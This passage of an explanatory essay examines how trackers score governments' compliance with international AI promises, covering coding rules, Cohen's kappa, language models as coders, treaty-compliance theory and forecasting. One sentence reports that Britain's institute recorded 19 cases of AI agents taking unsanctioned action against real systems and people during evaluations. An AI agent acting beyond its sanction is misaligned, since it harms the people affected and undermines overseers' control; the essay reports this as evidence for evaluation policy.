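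Each rule is reasonable. The "any relevant action" rule shows whether a government has completely ignored its promise, and the "existence" rule shows whether there is an institution to hold responsible. The rule on funding and tests shows whether the institution is active in public. The stage rule shows what is still missing, which for Britain and the United States is legal force.

A total can also stay the same while the facts behind it change. In December 2024, the American body would have scored 75 for that year under the rule on funding and tests, because it had a budget and had published tests of American models but none of a Chinese model. It scores 75 again for 2026, when it published tests of Chinese models but none of an American one. The stage rule would not show this change either, unless the coder recorded the date and subject of the latest test.

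A scoring rule that required the power to block a dangerous model's release would, on present evidence, give all three countries zero. That power is rare elsewhere too. In the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues mapped, almost every body that evaluates AI lacks the power to act on what it finds.

These rules also give no credit for important findings. Schwab and colleagues report that across ten evaluation runs, Britain's institute recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. A tracker that counts publications would score that account no higher than a routine test result.

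### Whether two coders would agree

Even with a clear rule, a score is only as reliable as the coder who applies the rule. How often two coders agree is not enough to measure that reliability, because if nearly every country gets full marks, they will agree most of the time even if they are guessing.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

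Observed agreement is the share of cases on which the coders gave the same score. Expected agreement is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each coder uses each score. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Suppose two coders score 20 states. Each gives full marks to all but one, but they mark down different states, so they agree on the other 18, or 90%. By chance, both would give full marks 0.95 × 0.95 of the time and both would withhold them 0.05 × 0.05 of the time, which adds up to 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, so the coders' agreement is no evidence that they can identify the same failing state.

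Now suppose each coder gives full marks to ten states, and they again agree on 18 of the 20. Expected agreement is only 0.5, so kappa is 0.8, and the same 90% agreement is good evidence that the rule works.

In the extreme case of the G20's New Delhi promise on AI, Raina and Batra gave all twenty members +1. If a second coder did the same, observed and expected agreement would both be 100%, and the formula would give zero divided by zero. Agreement between coders on a promise that every member kept doesn't show whether they can recognise a failure.

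Kappa can be misleading when failures are rare. In the first example, it would have risen from −0.05 to 1 if one coder had moved a single failing grade to the state that the other coder failed. A tracker should test many cases, include plenty of likely failures, and publish the raw counts beside kappa. On a three-point scale, it should also use weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between +1 and −1 as worse than one between +1 and 0.

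Coders can agree closely when applying a rule that isn't a good one. Two coders would almost always agree on whether a government had attended a meeting, but much less often on whether it had taken "strong action". The first question produces more reliable scores, but the second may be closer to what people want to know. Until trackers publish how often their coders agree, nobody can say how much of the difference between their scores comes from the coders.

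### Language models as coders

Language models could make double coding much cheaper. The closest evidence comes from Cole and colleagues' study of policy surveys, in which GPT-4o usually chose at least one of the same codes as an official, partly because it assigned so many codes. Calculating kappa separately for each code would show how far the agreement exceeded chance.

That study also tested an easier task than scoring compliance, since one document is usually enough to tell whether a policy is a grant or a regulation. Scoring whether a government kept its promise may require searching for missing evidence, judging several weak actions and calling a ministry. None of the ten trackers appears to have published a test of language models against human coders on compliance scores.

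In such a test, a model could repeat the Toronto reports' published scores without applying the rule, because the reports have been online for years and it may have seen them in training. Researchers should therefore use new promises, or hide the names and dates. They would still need a second coder, since running the same model twice may produce the same mistake both times. They could sensibly start by having a model score every entry, then have people review the entries where it disagrees with the human coder, along with a random sample of the rest.

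### Do states mean to keep their promises?

Perfectly reliable scores would still leave open what high compliance means. Scholars of international relations have argued about this since the early 1990s.

Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply with their treaties. They admit that they cannot prove this, but think the opposite view, that states comply only when it suits them, cannot be proved either. Officials have limited time, so they tend to follow an existing rule rather than reassess every week whether it is worth following. States also help write the treaties they join, so the terms are likely to suit them. And most governments accept that they ought to obey the law.

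Chayes and Chayes think states usually fall short of their commitments because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to carry it out, or the change takes years, rather than because they deliberately cheat. The remedies are then clearer rules, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing.

Downs and colleagues disputed this view in 1996. They argued that states choose which treaties to write, so a low rate of violations may mean only that they chose easy ones. Their example was a school board member who concludes that rehearsals are useless because the orchestra still makes few mistakes after the board cut its rehearsals by 75%, when the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

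Their examples come mostly from arms control and the environment. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union cut the number of launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. States made most of their cuts in the gases covered by the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, before they had ratified it.

The more a treaty demands, the more a state can gain by cheating. In a simplified model, a state will keep its promise if

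G ≤ L × (d + d² + … + dⁿ)

Here G is what a country gains by cheating once, L is what it loses in each period of punishment, n is the number of periods, and d is how much it values the next period compared with this one. Downs and colleagues set d at 0.95 in their example of two countries with 100% tariffs. Two periods of punishment then deter any gain up to 1.85 times L, and even permanent punishment deters only gains up to 19 times L. In the example, two periods are enough to support a 5% tariff cut, and the deepest cut that any length of punishment can support is about 37%.

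Downs and colleagues also point to an ambitious treaty that states did violate, the naval treaty agreed in Washington after the First World War. It let countries convert warships into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Two American carriers came closer to 36,000, and Japan, according to a historian they cite, broke the rules systematically and often in secret. Vague wording and a lack of capacity don't explain these violations very well.

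They concede that a few deep agreements, such as the one that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe, had little enforcement, though the collapse of the Soviet Union makes those cases hard to interpret. Depth is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty.

### Does signing change anything?

Later researchers tried to estimate what states would have done without signing. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) examines Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), under which states promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations and other countries in 76%, so at first sight the rule seems to reduce the rate of restrictions by 50 percentage points.

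But the IMF encourages countries to sign once they have removed their restrictions. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the four years before they signed, so the treaty may have mainly selected countries that were already willing to comply.

Beth Simmons, who had studied the same rule earlier, estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein tried to adjust for motives that nobody can observe, such as a government's commitment to open markets, and estimated an effect about half as large, 13 percentage points.

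Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. A government that intends to comply is more likely to sign, and once it has signed, breaking its word could damage its reputation. It may also change its policy early because it plans to sign, in which case some of the improvement before signing is an effect of the treaty.

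Simmons and Hopkins also disputed the statistics. When they reran von Stein's model with and without the correction for hidden motives, the estimated effect fell only from 16.4 to 12.9 points. Most of the gap between 27 and 13 therefore came from other choices, especially how each model handled time. The 12.9 estimate is very uncertain, with a range from about −4 to 29. They then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and got effects close to the original 27.

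Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, argued that existing methods for dealing with selection had significant limitations. Specialists with three decades of data on more than 100 countries disagree about the effect of one clause, so AI trackers with a few years of data should make only very modest claims about cause and effect.

### The AI record under both views

The summit promises on AI fit the argument of Downs and colleagues well. The G20's perfect score was for a promise to continue discussions, and the EU met its AI investment target years early. There are few clear cases of governments breaking precise AI promises, perhaps because they had little to gain from breaking most of the promises they made.

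The Global Governance Program interprets the same record more favourably. It argues in its manual that leaders would not spend so much time negotiating texts they did not intend to honour. Chayes and Chayes make a similar point about treaties, but add that states also negotiate carefully to limit their own obligations. The weakened wording of the Seoul plan for risk thresholds suggests that states did this in Seoul too.

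Chayes and Chayes do better at explaining missed deadlines in binding law. Most EU members were late in notifying the Commission of their contact point under the AI Act. They had little to gain from the delay, so slow administration is a more likely cause than defiance. The same is probably true of the American agencies that missed deadlines for AI reports and guidance. But a lack of capacity cannot explain every case. The American government told its testing centre to stop publishing reports on AI models even though it had the staff and money to continue.

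The deepest AI rules also appeared where enforcement was strongest, as Downs and colleagues would expect. Unlike the summits, the EU has courts and a Commission that can act against members and companies. According to Vilas Dhar's foreword to the Global Index, the EU's AI Act accounts for roughly two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries have gained since the first edition.

Selection affects the AI record as well. Eleven governments, counting the EU, signed the Seoul statement on safety institutes in May 2024, and at least five of them had already set up or announced a testing body. A tracker that credited the statement for those five bodies would repeat the mistake von Stein warned about. But Britain and the United States announced theirs at the Bletchley summit, so the prospect of a summit may have led them to act sooner, much as Simmons and Hopkins suggest for treaties.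 With eleven signatories and few similar countries outside the group, nobody can separate the effect of selection from the effect of the summits.

Many of the bodies that now apply AI rules also predate the commitments. Four in five of the institutions mapped by Schwab and colleagues had mandates from before the rise of general-purpose AI.

The Global Governance Program tries to estimate potential impact by multiplying each member's compliance score by the size of its economy. For an emergency G20 summit in March 2020, the United States scored only 59% on compliance but ranked second on potential impact because its economy is so large. The formula shows whose compliance matters most, but not whether members complied because of the promise. For AI, the number of leading developers in a country would probably be a better weight than the size of its economy.

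### What a forecaster can use

The trackers' existing scores are a poor starting point for forecasting whether governments would comply with stronger international rules on AI, such as a limit on the most dangerous training runs that foreign inspectors would check. But the trackers contain more useful evidence than their total scores suggest.

The trackers are most helpful for judging promises that resemble past ones. Governments delivered the G7's workplan on AI and energy, its system for monitoring the Hiroshima code and the UN's scientific panel, all of which had somebody responsible for the work. The Seoul plan for thresholds had a date but nobody responsible for it, and it appears to have lapsed. These cases are few and not a random sample, but they justify more confidence in a new promise that names a responsible body than in a pledge that "we will work together".

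Trackers can also help forecasters correct optimistic timetables. The Council of Europe's convention will require each party to have an independent oversight body. Given the EU's delays with contact points, forecasters should expect many parties to be late, even if they intend to comply.

The scores can contain less evidence than their number suggests. The G7's AI record covers seven promises and eight members, which gives 56 scores. Suppose all 56 were perfect. If they were independent, a true failure rate above about 5% would be unlikely, because it would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. But members often act together, as they did in setting up the Hiroshima Process. If there were only seven independent events, the same reasoning would allow a failure rate of up to about 35%.

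The main problem is that no government has yet had to make sacrifices to keep an international promise about advanced AI while a rival stood to gain from breaking it. More data of the same kind would not solve this. The nearest evidence comes from companies, some of which have made their pledges to pause dangerous work depend on what competitors do. That is a bad sign for voluntary limits, though states have tools that companies lack, such as inspections and trade penalties.

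To predict compliance with a stronger rule, a forecaster should therefore look first at the rule itself: how much a state would gain by cheating, how soon others would notice, and what they would do about it. Chayes and Chayes would also consider whether the duty is clear and whether poorer members can afford to carry it out. Both sides of their debate value monitoring, but Downs and colleagues insist that detection matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. A tracker can detect cheating but can't make other governments react to it.

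Past scores also cannot show how governments would behave after a major shock. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument from Chatham House that real coordination on AI will become feasible only after a cross-border crisis, and only where there are existing institutions to build on. They also cite the possibility that voluntary commitments will gradually become shared tests and market expectations. Trackers could help detect this gradual change, for example by recording when several governments begin to require the same test. A crisis, however, would change what governments want, and could quickly make a forecast based on years of easy promises useless.

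Trackers could make their records more useful for forecasting by describing each promise when governments make it, before anyone knows the outcome. They would estimate how much the promise demands, how much each signatory was already doing, and what would happen to a government that broke it. In a few years, researchers could compare easy promises with demanding ones, which none of the present scores allow.
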